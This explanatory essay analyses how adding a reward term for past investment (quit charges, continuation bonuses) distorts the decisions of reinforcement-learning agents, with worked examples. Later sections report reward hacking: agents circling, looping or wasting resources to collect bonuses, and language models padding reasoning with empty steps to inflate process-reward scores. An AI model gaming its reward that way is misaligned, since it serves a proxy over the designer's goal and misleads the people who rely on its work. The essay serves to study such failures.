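# Sunk-cost effects in learned policies: how a reward term for past investment changes the problem being solved

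## Sunk costs and the Bellman equation

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has already been spent, cannot be recovered, and does not affect future rewards or the chances of getting them. Economists hold that sunk costs should not influence decisions, but they often do, a tendency psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. Something similar can happen to artificial agents that learn from a numerical reward. If a designer includes past spending in the reward, perhaps because the reward copies human preferences, the agent learns to solve a different problem from the one the designer began with. How much the two problems differ depends on the structure of the original, which mathematicians have had a standard way to write down since the 1950s.

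*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) gives an example adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. Two friends have tickets to a football game. One won his in a radio contest and the other paid $12. When a blizzard begins, the contest winner decides to stay at home because he would dislike three hours in the snow more than he would enjoy the game. His friend wants to go so as not to waste the $12. But he can't get the $12 back either way, so if the two men like football and hate snow as much as each other, they face the same choice.

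### What people do with a price already paid

Arkes and Blumer tested the idea at the box office of the Ohio University Theater. They randomly assigned the first 60 people who asked for a 1982–83 season ticket to pay the full $15, $13 or $8, and the seller explained the discounts as a promotion. They then dropped six people who had come as couples, since partners with different discounts would decide together whether to go. That left 18 buyers at full price, 19 at $13 and 17 at $8. The researchers used colour-coded stubs to count the tickets each group used.

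Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, against 3.32 in the $2-discount group and 3.29 in the $7-discount group. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were no longer significant.

The result is famous, but the evidence is rather thin. The first-half differences pass the usual 5% threshold only on one-sided tests (t = 1.79 and 1.83). In the overall analysis of variance, the half of the season was significant but price was not, and a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 one. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) adds that buyers may take a higher price as a sign of better plays. The seller's mention of a promotion probably weakened that signal but cannot have ruled it out. In the paper's own online experiment, 1,806 people bought entry to a paid counting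 task, knowing beforehand that the price would be drawn from $0.50, $1.50 and $2.50, so the price they drew gave no information about quality. Paying $2 more lengthened play by 1.1 minutes (0.09 standard deviations), on an average of just under 14 minutes.

Other designs find larger effects. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people earn a lottery with a 10% chance of $10 by counting letters in blocks of text, and then offered to swap it for one with a 20% chance of the same $10. Of the 268 people who had worked for the worse lottery, 23% kept it, compared with 7% of the 197 who had simply received it. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, found in a sample of 821 that having already invested either time or money shifted people's choice between two projects, and Bogdanov (2026) reports an effect of past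 mental effort. People seem to respond to sunk costs, but the size of the effect varies greatly with the set-up.

Why call the response an error? For a single choice the argument fits on one line, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues write it out. Someone who has paid a price p chooses an amount of use t so as to maximise

f(t) − p − c(t)

where f(t) is the benefit of using the thing that much and c(t) is the cost in time and trouble. At the best t, a little more use brings exactly as much extra benefit as extra cost: f′(t) = c′(t). The price has dropped out. It lowers the score of every option by the same amount, so it cannot change which option comes top.

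### A project as a decision problem

A project is harder because today's choice affects which choices will be open tomorrow. The standard tool for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent (a person, a firm or a program) is in a *state*, written s, which includes everything about the situation that affects the future. The agent picks an *action*, receives a *reward*, and moves to a new state s′, which may depend on chance. The reward is a number that is negative when the step costs more than it brings in. The *transitions* are the probabilities of the moves. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

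Rewards that come later usually count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, applies only to future rewards. A reward one period ahead has weight γ, a reward two periods ahead has weight γ², and so on. The *return* is the sum of all rewards with these weights, and the *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent acts as well as possible.

*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (2021) models a project as an agent moving through a network of stages, partly by chance, and incurring costs in the hope of reaching a goal with a reward. The agent may quit at any point. The simplest version has two actions. Quitting in state s yields q(s), which may be zero, and ends the project. Continuing costs c(s), yields any immediate benefit b(s), and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s). When the work is complete, the agent can only stop, and q(s)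 is the value of the finished product.

The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max { q(s), b(s) − c(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′) }

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words: the value of a project today is the better of two numbers. One is what the agent gets by quitting now. The other is this period's benefit, less this period's cost, plus the discounted average value of wherever the project may stand next period, on the assumption that the agent will choose well there too. The best action is whichever gives the larger number.

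For example, a firm can develop a product in two periods at a cost of 3 per period, with γ = 0.9 and no payoff from quitting. After the first period, it learns whether there is a market for the product, which has probability one half. The finished product will be worth 12 if there is a market and 2 otherwise. The solution starts with the last decision and works backward.

- With good news, finishing is worth −3 + 0.9 × 12 = 7.8, so the firm finishes.
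- With bad news, finishing is worth −3 + 0.9 × 2 = −1.2, so the firm quits and gets 0.
- At the outset, starting is worth −3 + 0.9 × (½ × 7.8 + ½ × 0) = 0.51, so the firm starts.

The best policy is to start and to stop on bad news. By then the firm has spent 3, and that 3 appears nowhere in the comparison between −1.2 and 0. Had the first period cost 300, the comparison at that point would be the same. (The firm would have been foolish to start, but that is a separate decision, and an earlier one.)

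### Why the past drops out

The example generalises, and the proof is short. It needs a symbol for what the agent has spent. Let K be the *investment stock*, the running total of past investment. It begins at zero, and each period of continuing adds that period's cost:

K′ = K + c(s)

The unit can be dollars, hours or anything else that gets used up. If the agent can fully observe K, the state becomes the pair (s, K). The best choice still never depends on K, provided two premises hold.

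- The reward premise: K does not affect future rewards. The benefits b, the costs c and the quitting payoff q depend on s alone.
- The transition premise: K does not affect where the project goes next. The probability of reaching s′ depends on s and the action alone.

Suppose first that the project has a deadline, period T, at which the agent must stop. Its value there is V_T(s, K) = q(s), and by the reward premise that number is the same for every K. Next take any earlier period t, and suppose that the value one period later is already known to be free of K, so that V_{t+1}(s′, K′) is just V_{t+1}(s′). The Bellman equation for period t is

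V_t(s, K) = max { q(s), b(s) − c(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s) V_{t+1}(s′, K + c(s)) }

The stock enters the right-hand side in one place only, inside next period's value, and that value does not vary with it. So K can go:

V_t(s, K) = max { q(s), b(s) − c(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s) V_{t+1}(s′) }

Neither of the two expressions in the braces depends on K, because q, b and c are independent of K by the reward premise and P is by the transition premise. Their maximum, and which of them is larger, therefore don't depend on K either. Since the claim holds at T, it holds at T − 1, then at T − 2, and so on back to the start, by backward induction.

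If a project has no deadline, γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, we can start with a guess of zero for every state and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The guesses converge to the true value function. The first guess does not depend on K, and by the argument just given, neither does any later guess, so the true value function does not depend on K either.

When quitting and continuing have the same value, an agent can use K, or any other irrelevant fact, to break the tie without losing anything. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that K can never make a worse action better.

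It also holds s fixed. A project that has used nine tenths of its budget is usually close to completion, which is a good reason to continue because less remains to be paid. But that reason depends on the remaining cost, which s captures, and not on K. In real projects K and progress tend to rise together, so a manager who continues more readily late in a project may be responding to either.

The two premises can fail separately. Ronayne and colleagues build the reward premise into their definition of the sunk-cost effect, which requires that the resources already spent do not directly affect the utility of the options. They contrast this with learning the violin, where hours of practice make playing more enjoyable and so affect future reward. The transition premise fails if, for example, earlier spending has emptied the account that must pay for the next stage. Neither the practice nor the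 emptied account is a sunk cost in the strict sense. A designer who writes K into an agent's reward breaks the reward premise but leaves the project's transitions unchanged.

### Learned policies and the measure of error

So far the agent has been given the rewards and probabilities and has computed the answer from them. In reinforcement learning it has neither, so it tries actions, observes the reward and the next state, and adjusts its policy towards actions that have led to more reward. The result is a learned policy, meaning one fitted to a reward by trial and error.

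Q-learning is a standard example. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is a small step size. The term in square brackets is the difference between the new estimate, based on r and the new state, and the old one. If the agent can store a separate estimate for every state and action, tries each of them often enough, and shrinks α at a suitable rate, the estimates converge on the solution of the Bellman equation. Policies that use large neural networks lack that guarantee and only approximate the solution.

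Training moves a policy toward a solution of the Bellman equation for the reward it is given. The reward r enters the update as a single number, and nothing in the procedure separates the part that reflects the project's real costs and benefits from a part that someone added for past investment. Better training therefore brings the policy closer to solving the problem defined by that reward, whether or not it is the problem the designer cares about.

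This makes it necessary to fix a yardstick before adding anything. Call the decision problem without any added term the *base problem*, and the total discounted reward counted in it the *base return*. The error of a policy π that starts in state s₀ is the base return it gives up:

Loss(π) = V(s₀) − V^π(s₀)

where V is the best achievable value in the base problem and V^π is the base return that π actually earns on average. The loss is never negative, and it is zero only if π does as well as possible. *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* likewise compares its biased agents with an optimal one that has no bias. Total reward, with the added term included, would make a poor yardstick: an agent that collects a bonus for persisting can post a higher and higher score while it completes products worth less than the cost of completing them.

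If the firm with the two-period product always finishes what it starts, it gets −1.2 after bad news, when stopping would give it 0. At the outset, this policy is worth −3 + 0.9 × (½ × 7.8 − ½ × 1.2) = −0.03, compared with 0.51 for the best policy. The loss of 0.54 is enough to make a worthwhile project not worth starting.

The firm shows *over-persistence*, meaning that it continues after the available evidence has made stopping better. Its rule does not depend on K, so it would also finish if the first period had been free. A firm that finishes only because it has already spent 3 would behave identically in this example and lose the same 0.54. The only way to tell the two firms apart is to change K while holding s fixed, which careful tests on animals and AI models try to do.

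## How a reward term for past investment changes the problem

In the base problem, changing K while holding s fixed never changes which action is best. A designer might add a *sunk-cost term*, an extra reward or penalty whose size depends on K, to discourage an agent from giving up too early. With this term, changing K alone can change which action is best.

### The new Bellman equation

The comparison is easier in a shorter notation. Let r(s, a) be the base reward for action a, which is b(s) − c(s) for continuing and q(s) for quitting. Let E stand for the average over the possible next states, with a value of zero once the project has ended. The old equation is then

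V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

and the new one is

W(s, K) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + b(K, a) + γ E W(s′, K′) ]

Here b(K, a) is the sunk-cost term. It is unrelated to the benefit b(s), which is now part of r. K′ is next period's stock, which is K + c(s) if the agent continues.

Both equations have the same base reward r(s, a) and the same probabilities used in the expectation E. The new term b(K, a) changes the value of an action today. The last term also differs, because W(s′, K′) includes every bonus and charge that the agent expects from the next period on. Their size depends on K′, which today's action helps to set.

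The reward term breaks the backward induction that removed K from the base problem. That proof began at the deadline, where the value was the same for every K. If stopping with the work unfinished carries a penalty equal to a share of K, the value at the deadline depends on K, and that dependence carries back to every earlier period. The agent therefore needs both s and K to choose well, but not the rest of the history. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) proves for a related class of problems that the current state and the accumulated costs are enough to compute an optimal policy.

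A learning agent learns W without special instruction. In Q-learning, the reward in the update becomes r + b, and the maximum is taken over estimates for (s′, K′) that earlier updates have already adjusted for charges and bonuses. With enough training, and if it can observe K, the agent acts as an *anticipating planner*, one that counts future charges and bonuses as real reward and accounts for how K will grow.

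Models of human bias often start from a simpler *present-only planner*, which applies the term to its current choice and assumes that its later choices will be unbiased. It ranks actions by r(s, a) + b(K, a) + γ E V(s′), where V is the original value function, computed without the added term.

### Two distortions

How far the term pushes an anticipating planner off course depends on the gap between the values of its two actions. Write Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) for the value of an action in the base problem, and write W(s′, K′) as V(s′) plus whatever the term has added to it. The advantage of continuing over quitting is then the sum of three parts:

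- the base advantage, Q(s, continue) − Q(s, quit)
- the *immediate distortion*, b(K, continue) − b(K, quit)
- the *anticipation distortion*, γ E [ W(s′, K + c(s)) − V(s′) ]

The immediate distortion arises because the term favours one action over the other at the current K. The anticipation distortion arises because today's action affects the agent's later stock, and therefore its later charges and bonuses. Quitting adds nothing to the anticipation distortion because it ends the project. If the agent is choosing between continuing with a small investment and continuing with a large one, each option has its own expression for this later effect, and the anticipation distortion is the difference between the two.

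Suppose the firm with the two-period product must now pay half of what it has spent if it stops before finishing. When bad news arrives, K is 3. Finishing still has a base advantage of −1.2, but the immediate distortion is +1.5. There is no anticipation distortion, because a finished product incurs no charge. The sum is +0.3, so the firm finishes a product it should drop.

At the outset K is zero, so the immediate distortion is also zero. But bad news is now worth −1.2 to the firm instead of 0, which gives an anticipation distortion of 0.9 × ½ × (−1.2) = −0.54. Adding this to the base advantage of starting, 0.51, gives −0.03, so a firm that anticipates the charge never starts.

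The two distortions reduce base return only if together they are large enough to reverse the sign of the base advantage. If the firm had to pay only 30% of its past spending, it would still start, stop on bad news and pay the charge of 0.9. Starting and then stopping on bad news is the best policy for the base problem, so the firm would lose no base return.

The anticipation distortion itself has two sources, which we can separate by adding and subtracting W(s′, K):

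W(s′, K + c) − V(s′) = [ W(s′, K) − V(s′) ] + [ W(s′, K + c) − W(s′, K) ]

The difference W(s′, K) − V(s′) comes from carrying today's stock into tomorrow, and would exist even if continuing were free. The difference W(s′, K + c) − W(s′, K) comes from adding c to the stock. Only this second difference gives the agent a reason to invest, or to avoid investing, for the sake of the term. It accounts for the whole −0.54 for the firm at the outset, because there is no stock to carry yet.

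### Three forms of the term

A designer who wants past investment to count must decide when the agent receives a reward or penalty for it. In the formulas below, the *weight* λ scales the reward term.

- A *quit charge* takes λK away when the agent abandons the project: b(K, quit) = −λK and b(K, continue) = 0.
- A *continuation bonus* adds λK in each period in which the agent continues: b(K, quit) = 0 and b(K, continue) = λK.
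- An unconditional term adds λK (or subtracts it) whatever the agent does.

Theoretical work on sunk-cost bias usually uses the quit charge. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, treat it as a mental penalty for giving up, drawing on earlier work on how people keep mental accounts of what they have paid. *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* adopts the same charge and suggests that λ naturally lies between 0 and 1. A negative λ would describe someone who believes that stopping will recover part of the money.

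The quit charge and the continuation bonus produce the same immediate distortion, λK in favour of continuing, so a present-only planner behaves identically under either. An anticipating planner behaves differently because a larger K can only make its future worse under the charge, where each extra unit raises the penalty for stopping, and can only make it better under the bonus. The charge therefore discourages investment and the bonus encourages it, although a designer could use either to express the same reluctance to give up.

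An unconditional term causes no immediate distortion. It would be harmless if the agent could not affect K, but continuing raises K, so the anticipation distortion remains. To stay unconditional, the term must also still apply after the agent quits. In many training set-ups, quitting ends the episode and every later reward is zero by default, which turns the term into a continuation bonus.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for behaviour that a classifier cannot tell from an expert's. One common version of that reward is never negative. Agents trained on it may move in loops or take tiny steps near the expert's path, because every further step earns reward and finishing earns nothing more. Another version is never positive, and agents may end the episode early to avoid further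 penalties. In an example with three states and γ = 0.99, the expert goes straight to the goal in two steps. With the paper's reward values, doubling back once on the way raises the discounted reward from about 0.77 to 1.06.

Experiments show both failures. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with positive rewards failed to learn the task in any environment, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task with several possible endings, they led to shorter episodes but a lower success rate. None of these rewards depended on past investment, so the experiments are only a parallel to the sunk-cost case. They suggest that trained agents respond to the sign of a small per-step reward and to what happens to it when the episode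 ends.

### A quit charge as a surcharge with a refund

Without discounting (γ = 1), the quit charge can be rewritten exactly in a form that makes its effect on a planner that anticipates it easier to see. Let K be the agent's total spending, which starts at zero. Completing the project yields R, and if the project ends in any other way, the agent is charged λ times the final value of K.

If the project ends unfinished, the agent's total is

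−K − λK = −(1 + λ)K

If the agent completes it, the total is

R − K = R − (1 + λ)K + λK

The amount −(1 + λ)K appears in both, so the quit charge gives the same total as a scheme in which every cost is 1 + λ times as high and the agent gets λK back on completion. The two totals agree on every path the project can take, and therefore for every policy. Benefits along the way, or a payoff from quitting, would add the same amount to both totals. If the agent starts with past investment K₀, the totals differ by a constant λK₀, which cannot affect any choice.

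If completion is certain, the refund cancels the surcharge and the quit charge makes no difference. If completion is uncertain, the expected charge is λ times the probability of failure times the average amount spent on failed attempts. The charge therefore penalizes failed projects, and an agent that anticipates it will turn down risky projects that are worth trying.

Kleinberg and colleagues use a simpler equivalence, in which subtracting λK from the payoff of quitting has the same effect on the current choice as adding λK to the reward at the goal. This holds in their planning problems, which involve no randomness, so an agent that continues can count on reaching the goal. If the agent might fail, the added reward is worth only λK times the probability of reaching the goal, and the two versions can lead to different actions.

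Kawase and Nakayoshi (2026), in *Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias*, study a case with a surcharge and no refund. A seller receives one offer a day and pays a holding cost c for each day she waits. When she sells, she also feels a penalty of λ times the holding costs she has paid so far. The process always ends in a sale, so every outcome carries the penalty and none earns a refund. Kawase and Nakayoshi prove that a seller who anticipates the growing penalty behaves exactly like an unbiased seller whose holding cost is (1 + λ)c.

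She therefore sells earlier, which is not what people usually expect of someone who cares about sunk costs. Suppose that offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8 and that holding costs 1 a day. With no deadline in sight, the lowest offer θ worth taking is the one at which the expected gain from seeing one more offer equals the cost of waiting for it:

(8 − θ)² / 16 = (1 + λ)c

An unbiased seller (λ = 0) accepts any offer of 4 or more. With λ = 1, the term doubles the effective cost of waiting, and the threshold falls to 8 − 4√2, or about 2.34. When the seller has 12 days, her expected profit drops modestly, from 5.000 to 4.757.

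Discounting breaks the exact match because the agent pays its costs now and the charge later, so it can gain by delaying quitting. Suppose that an agent has spent 100 on a project and learns that it can never succeed, with λ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and no deadline. Quitting now incurs a charge of 50. Keeping the project alive at 3 per period forever has a discounted cost of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. An anticipating planner therefore keeps paying, giving up 30 in base return to avoid a charge that exists only in its reward function. This could not happen with γ = 1 and a charge on every unfinished ending, because each period of delay would increase both the costs and the charge.

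### The slot machine

The opposite effects of a charge and a bonus are easy to see in a small example from *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, a slot machine that pays $10 with probability 1/3. The first round costs a promotional $3, the second costs the usual $4, and there is no third. The player has λ = 1/3 and doesn't discount.

The first round has an expected profit of 10/3 − 3 = 1/3, and a second round has an expected profit of 10/3 − 4 = −2/3. A player with no bias therefore follows the best policy, which is to play once and stop.

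A present-only planner with a quit charge also begins, because K is zero and it plans as if it will behave sensibly later. If it loses, K is 3 and quitting now carries a charge of 1. It plays again because playing is worth −2/3, which is better than −1. It loses the first round two times in three, so its true expected profit is 1/3 + 2/3 × (−2/3) = −1/9. This is the familiar sunk-cost bias of a gambler who stays at the machine after losing money.

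An agent that learns from a reward with the same penalty for quitting behaves quite differently. Its expectations depend on which endings trigger the penalty, a detail the designer may not have considered.

Suppose first that the agent is penalized only if it quits by choice. After a loss it would play again, for the same reason as the present-only planner, and that position is worth −2/3. Unlike that planner, the trained agent has learned this before it starts. It declines to play because it values the first round at 1/3 + 2/3 × (−2/3) = −1/9, while declining is worth 0 because K is still zero.

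Now suppose the charge applies after every ending without a prize. If the agent played a second round and lost again, K would be 7 and the charge 7/3. A second round is then worth −2/3 − 2/3 × 7/3 = −20/9, which is worse than quitting at −1. The agent would therefore stop after one loss, as the best policy does. But stopping would incur a charge of 1, so the first round is worth 1/3 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3, and the agent again declines to play.

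A continuation bonus reverses this result. After a loss, the agent has K = 3 and collects a bonus of 1 for playing again, which makes the second round worth −2/3 + 1 = 1/3. The first round brings no bonus because K is zero, but a loss leads to the second round, so the first round's value is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. The agent therefore plays, and plays again if it loses, even though its true expected profit is −1/9.

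| Player (λ = 1/3) | What it does | Value it puts on the first round | Base return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No term | Plays once | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Present-only planner, quit charge | Plays again after a loss | 1/3 | −1/9 | 4/9 |
| Trained on a quit charge for voluntary quitting | Declines to play | −1/9 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Trained on a quit charge for every ending without a prize | Declines to play | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
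| Trained on a continuation bonus | Plays again after a loss | 5/9 | −1/9 | 4/9 |

K is zero at the first round, so every form of the term is zero too, and the results there come entirely from the anticipation distortion. This distortion is −4/9 when the term penalizes voluntary quitting, −2/3 when it penalizes every ending without a prize, and +2/9 under the bonus. Making past spending count in favour of continuing can therefore keep an agent from starting or keep it from stopping, depending on the term's form.

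When λ is below 1/6, all of these players play exactly once, as they should. Above 1/6, the agent trained on a quit charge goes wrong. If it plays once and stops after a loss, its expected charge is 2/3 × 3λ = 2λ, which is then more than the expected profit of 1/3. The bonus makes a second round attractive when 3λ exceeds 2/3, so its threshold is λ = 2/9, and the present-only planner has the same threshold.

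### Investing to collect the bonus

The slot machine has only two rounds, which limits the total reward an agent can get from a continuation bonus. In a long project, the bonus can give the agent a reason to spend money even when the spending achieves nothing.

Suppose that the stock never fades and that the agent can waste one unit, spending it on something that doesn't help the project. The waste costs 1 today. It also raises K by 1 in every later period, and each period in which the agent continues then brings an extra λ. If the agent continues for ever, the extra bonuses are worth

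λγ + λγ² + λγ³ + … = λγ / (1 − γ)

With λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 4.95. The agent gains almost five units for each one it wastes, even though a 5% weight looks small.

Waste pays whenever λ is above (1 − γ)/γ. For γ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.11, and for γ = 0.99 it is only about 0.01, so the more weight an agent gives to the future, the smaller the bonus that can mislead it. The agent doesn't have to continue for ever, either. At λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, 23 further periods are enough to recover the wasted unit. (If the stock fades over time, the sum is smaller.)

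The same threshold determines whether an agent will take up a worthless project. If a project costs 1 per period and can never produce anything, an agent that starts from K = 0 and continues forever incurs discounted costs of 1/(1 − γ) = 100 and collects discounted bonuses of λγ/(1 − γ)² = 495. Its total reward is 395, although its base return is −100.

If the payment of λK is unconditional and continues after the agent quits, each unit spent brings in λγ/(1 − γ) regardless of what the agent does later. The altered problem is then the base problem with each cost multiplied by 1 − λγ/(1 − γ). At the same values of λ and γ, the multiplier is −3.95, so the agent treats each dollar of cost as nearly four dollars of income.

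The gain per wasted unit is the same however large K already is, so if wasting one unit yields a net gain, wasting a million yields a million times that gain. An agent with an unlimited budget therefore has no best policy, because it could always do better by wasting more. *Why wait?* (2026) finds a similar all-or-nothing pattern in the problem of when to consume a growing resource. If reward is proportional to consumption, the best plan is to consume everything now when γ times the growth factor is below 1, and to wait forever when it is above 1.

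Agents that pursue a bonus instead of the goal are an old problem in reinforcement learning. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received an extra reward for heading towards its goal and ended up riding in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to added rewards that do not come from a *potential*. A potential is a score attached to each state, and the agent receives the discounted change in the score as it moves. An agent that circles loses on the way back what it gained on the way out, so circling earns nothing. With a continuation bonus, the agent collects λK this period and λK or more the next, and never loses any of it later.

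In a newer case, described in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on mathematics problems. It received a reward for the right answer and a score for each reasoning step from a second model, called a process reward model. Its solutions grew longer and filled up with steps that contributed nothing to the solution, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, these empty steps still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Because the scores were above zero, each added step raised the total, which reached 146. The trained model was less accurate than one rewarded only for right answers.

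Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the summing of step rewards, because the possible total grows with the number of steps. In their experiments, training on the sum collapsed almost at once. When they instead valued a solution by its worst remaining step, process rewards gave results comparable to training on checked answers, with about 30% as many training steps.

Averaging the scores keeps the total bounded, but a policy can still raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried a reward in which 40% of the weight went to the share of steps marked correct, and found that models split their work into needless sub-steps to raise that share. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) deducts 0.3 for circular reasoning because models often repeat early steps that earn partial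 credit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every component added to a reward gives the policy another way to exploit it.

In all of these cases the agent earned its extra reward step by step, at a rate that did not rise with K, the amount already invested. A continuation bonus based on K grows as K does. Without discounting, a flat bonus of 0.05 per step totals 5 over 100 steps. If each step adds 1 to K, a bonus of 0.05K per step totals 247.5.

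## What the term costs, by how the planner foresees its own bias

In the slot machine example, a present-only planner kept playing after a loss, while a trained agent with the same quit charge never played. They differed only in what they assumed about their own later choices. Both *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* and Kawase and Nakayoshi work out how much base return a planner can lose through such assumptions, though they use quite different models.

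### Four planners

Suppose an agent with investment stock K faces a quit charge. We assume no discounting to keep the formulas short. The agent values quitting today at q(s) − λK, whatever it believes about the future. Its beliefs about its later choices determine the value it puts on the next state s′, and therefore on continuing.

The present-only planner from the previous section values the next state at V(s′), and the anticipating planner values it at W(s′, K′), which includes every later charge. A *fixed-label planner* assumes that today's term will apply, at its present size, to every later outcome, so it values the next state at V(s′) − λK, however much it is about to spend. A *self-predicting planner* foresees how a growing K will affect its later choices, as the anticipating planner does, but values those choices only by their base return.

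The anticipating and self-predicting planners both know what they will do later, but only the anticipating planner counts the charge for stopping when it decides whether to start. Suppose the firm with the two-period product must pay 39% of its past spending if it drops the product. Bad news arrives when K is 3, so the charge is 1.17. Finishing would lose 1.20, so either planner would stop on bad news. The self-predicting planner counts stopping as 0, values the project at 0.51 and starts it. The anticipating planner counts stopping as −1.17 and values the project at 0.51 − 0.45 × 1.17, or about −0.02, so it never starts.

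The two papers use "naive" and "sophisticated" for different planners. In *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, a naive agent is unaware of its bias, which makes it a present-only planner, and a sophisticated agent is a self-predicting planner. Kawase and Nakayoshi call the present-only planner "optimistic". Their naive agent is unaware that its bias will change, which makes it a fixed-label planner, and their sophisticated agent is an anticipating planner. The results can therefore seem to contradict each other, because one paper proves that naive agents can lose enormous amounts and the other proves that they lose nothing.

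### Always one more step

The network in *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* has no loops, and each node has a fixed cost for moving on. Reaching the target gives a reward of R, stopping anywhere else gives nothing, and there is no discounting. The agent continues as long as it values continuing at −λK or more.

In *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, the worst case for a present-only planner begins with two fair bets and then leads into a dead end. The costs are as follows.

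1. The first move costs R/2 and reaches the target with probability one half. It is worth exactly 0, and the planner breaks ties in favour of continuing, so it plays.
2. If it loses, it can make an identical bet, which is also worth 0. It loses both bets with probability one quarter, and K is then R.
3. From here no path leads to the target. The next move costs λR, but quitting carries a charge of λR. The planner believes that after one more move it will be free of bias and will quit without feeling any charge. Moving and quitting therefore look equally bad, and it moves.
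4. K is now (1 + λ)R, and the next move costs λ(1 + λ)R, which again equals the charge for quitting. The planner moves for the same reason, and keeps doing so until the path runs out.

Each move in the dead end multiplies K by 1 + λ. If the nodes after the start carry the numbers 1 to n, K reaches R(1 + λ)^(n−2) at the last of them. The planner spent R of that on the two bets, which were worth 0 on average, and wasted the rest. Since it enters the dead end one time in four, its expected base return is

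−¼R [ (1 + λ)^(n−2) − 1 ]

The paper gives −¼R(1 + λ)^(n−2), which differs by a constant R/4 and grows in the same way. An unbiased agent gets 0, so the whole amount is a loss. With a prize of 10, λ = 0.5 and n = 20, the planner loses about 3,700 on average. The result doesn't depend on the ties, because slightly lower costs in the dead end would make the planner strictly prefer to move.

The example is extreme, since each move must cost 1 + λ times as much as the one before, but it shows the most that the planner can waste in a dead end. The planner never makes a move it identifies as worthless if that move costs more than λK, so K can grow by a factor of at most 1 + λ per move. If every move costs the same, K grows by a constant amount per move and the waste builds up much more slowly.

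The early bets matter because they get the planner to invest at all. The paper compares them to promotions that lower the price of starting something risky or harmful, such as free stock for new customers of an investing app or free cigarettes from a tobacco company.

### Stopping early to avoid stopping late

A self-predicting planner can't fall into this trap. K is zero at the start, so it begins a project only if the base return it expects, after accounting for its own mistakes, is at least zero. It errs in the other direction by turning down projects that an unbiased agent would try.

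Suppose the prize is 10, a first attempt costs 4, a second costs 7, and each succeeds half the time. The best policy is to try once, for an expected return of 1. With λ = 0.5, quitting after a failure would incur a charge of 2, and trying again would have an expected loss of 2. The planner predicts that it would try again, which lowers the value of starting to 1 − ½ × 2 = 0. Its expected return is 0 when the best policy's is 1, so no guarantee of a fixed positive share of the best return can hold.

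Two facts still let us bound the loss in absolute terms. Let F be the best policy's average spending on failed attempts, which is the probability that it stops short of the target times the average amount it has spent when it does.

- The loss is at most λF. Imagine an agent that follows the best policy until that policy gives up, and then switches to the self-predicting rule. If it has spent K at that point, it goes on only if it expects to lose no more than λK by doing so. On average, the switch costs it at most λF. *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* proves by backward induction that the self-predicting planner does at least as well as this hybrid.
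- The loss is at most R − F. The planner's expected return is never negative, so it can't lose more than the whole of the best return. The best policy collects at most R and spends F on failures, so its return is at most R − F.

As F rises, λF goes up and R − F goes down. They meet at F = R / (1 + λ), so whatever F is, the smaller of the two is at most

λR / (1 + λ)

That is a third of the prize for λ = 0.5 and half of it for λ = 1.

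An anticipating planner under a quit charge obeys the same bound. It could copy the best policy and incur expected charges of at most λF, so its total is at least the best return minus λF. Its total is also at least zero, because it could decline to start. Its base return is at least as high as its total, because a charge can only lower the total.

The bound is probably too loose for small λ. The paper finds that in a project with only two decisions, a self-predicting planner loses at most R · (2 + λ − 2√(1 + λ)) / λ. At λ = 1 this is 0.17R, about a third of what the general bound allows. The planner can lose this much either by refusing to start or by starting and then making a second attempt that it should skip. If the cost of a move can depend on where the move leads, the loss in a two-decision project can come arbitrarily close to λR / (1 + λ).

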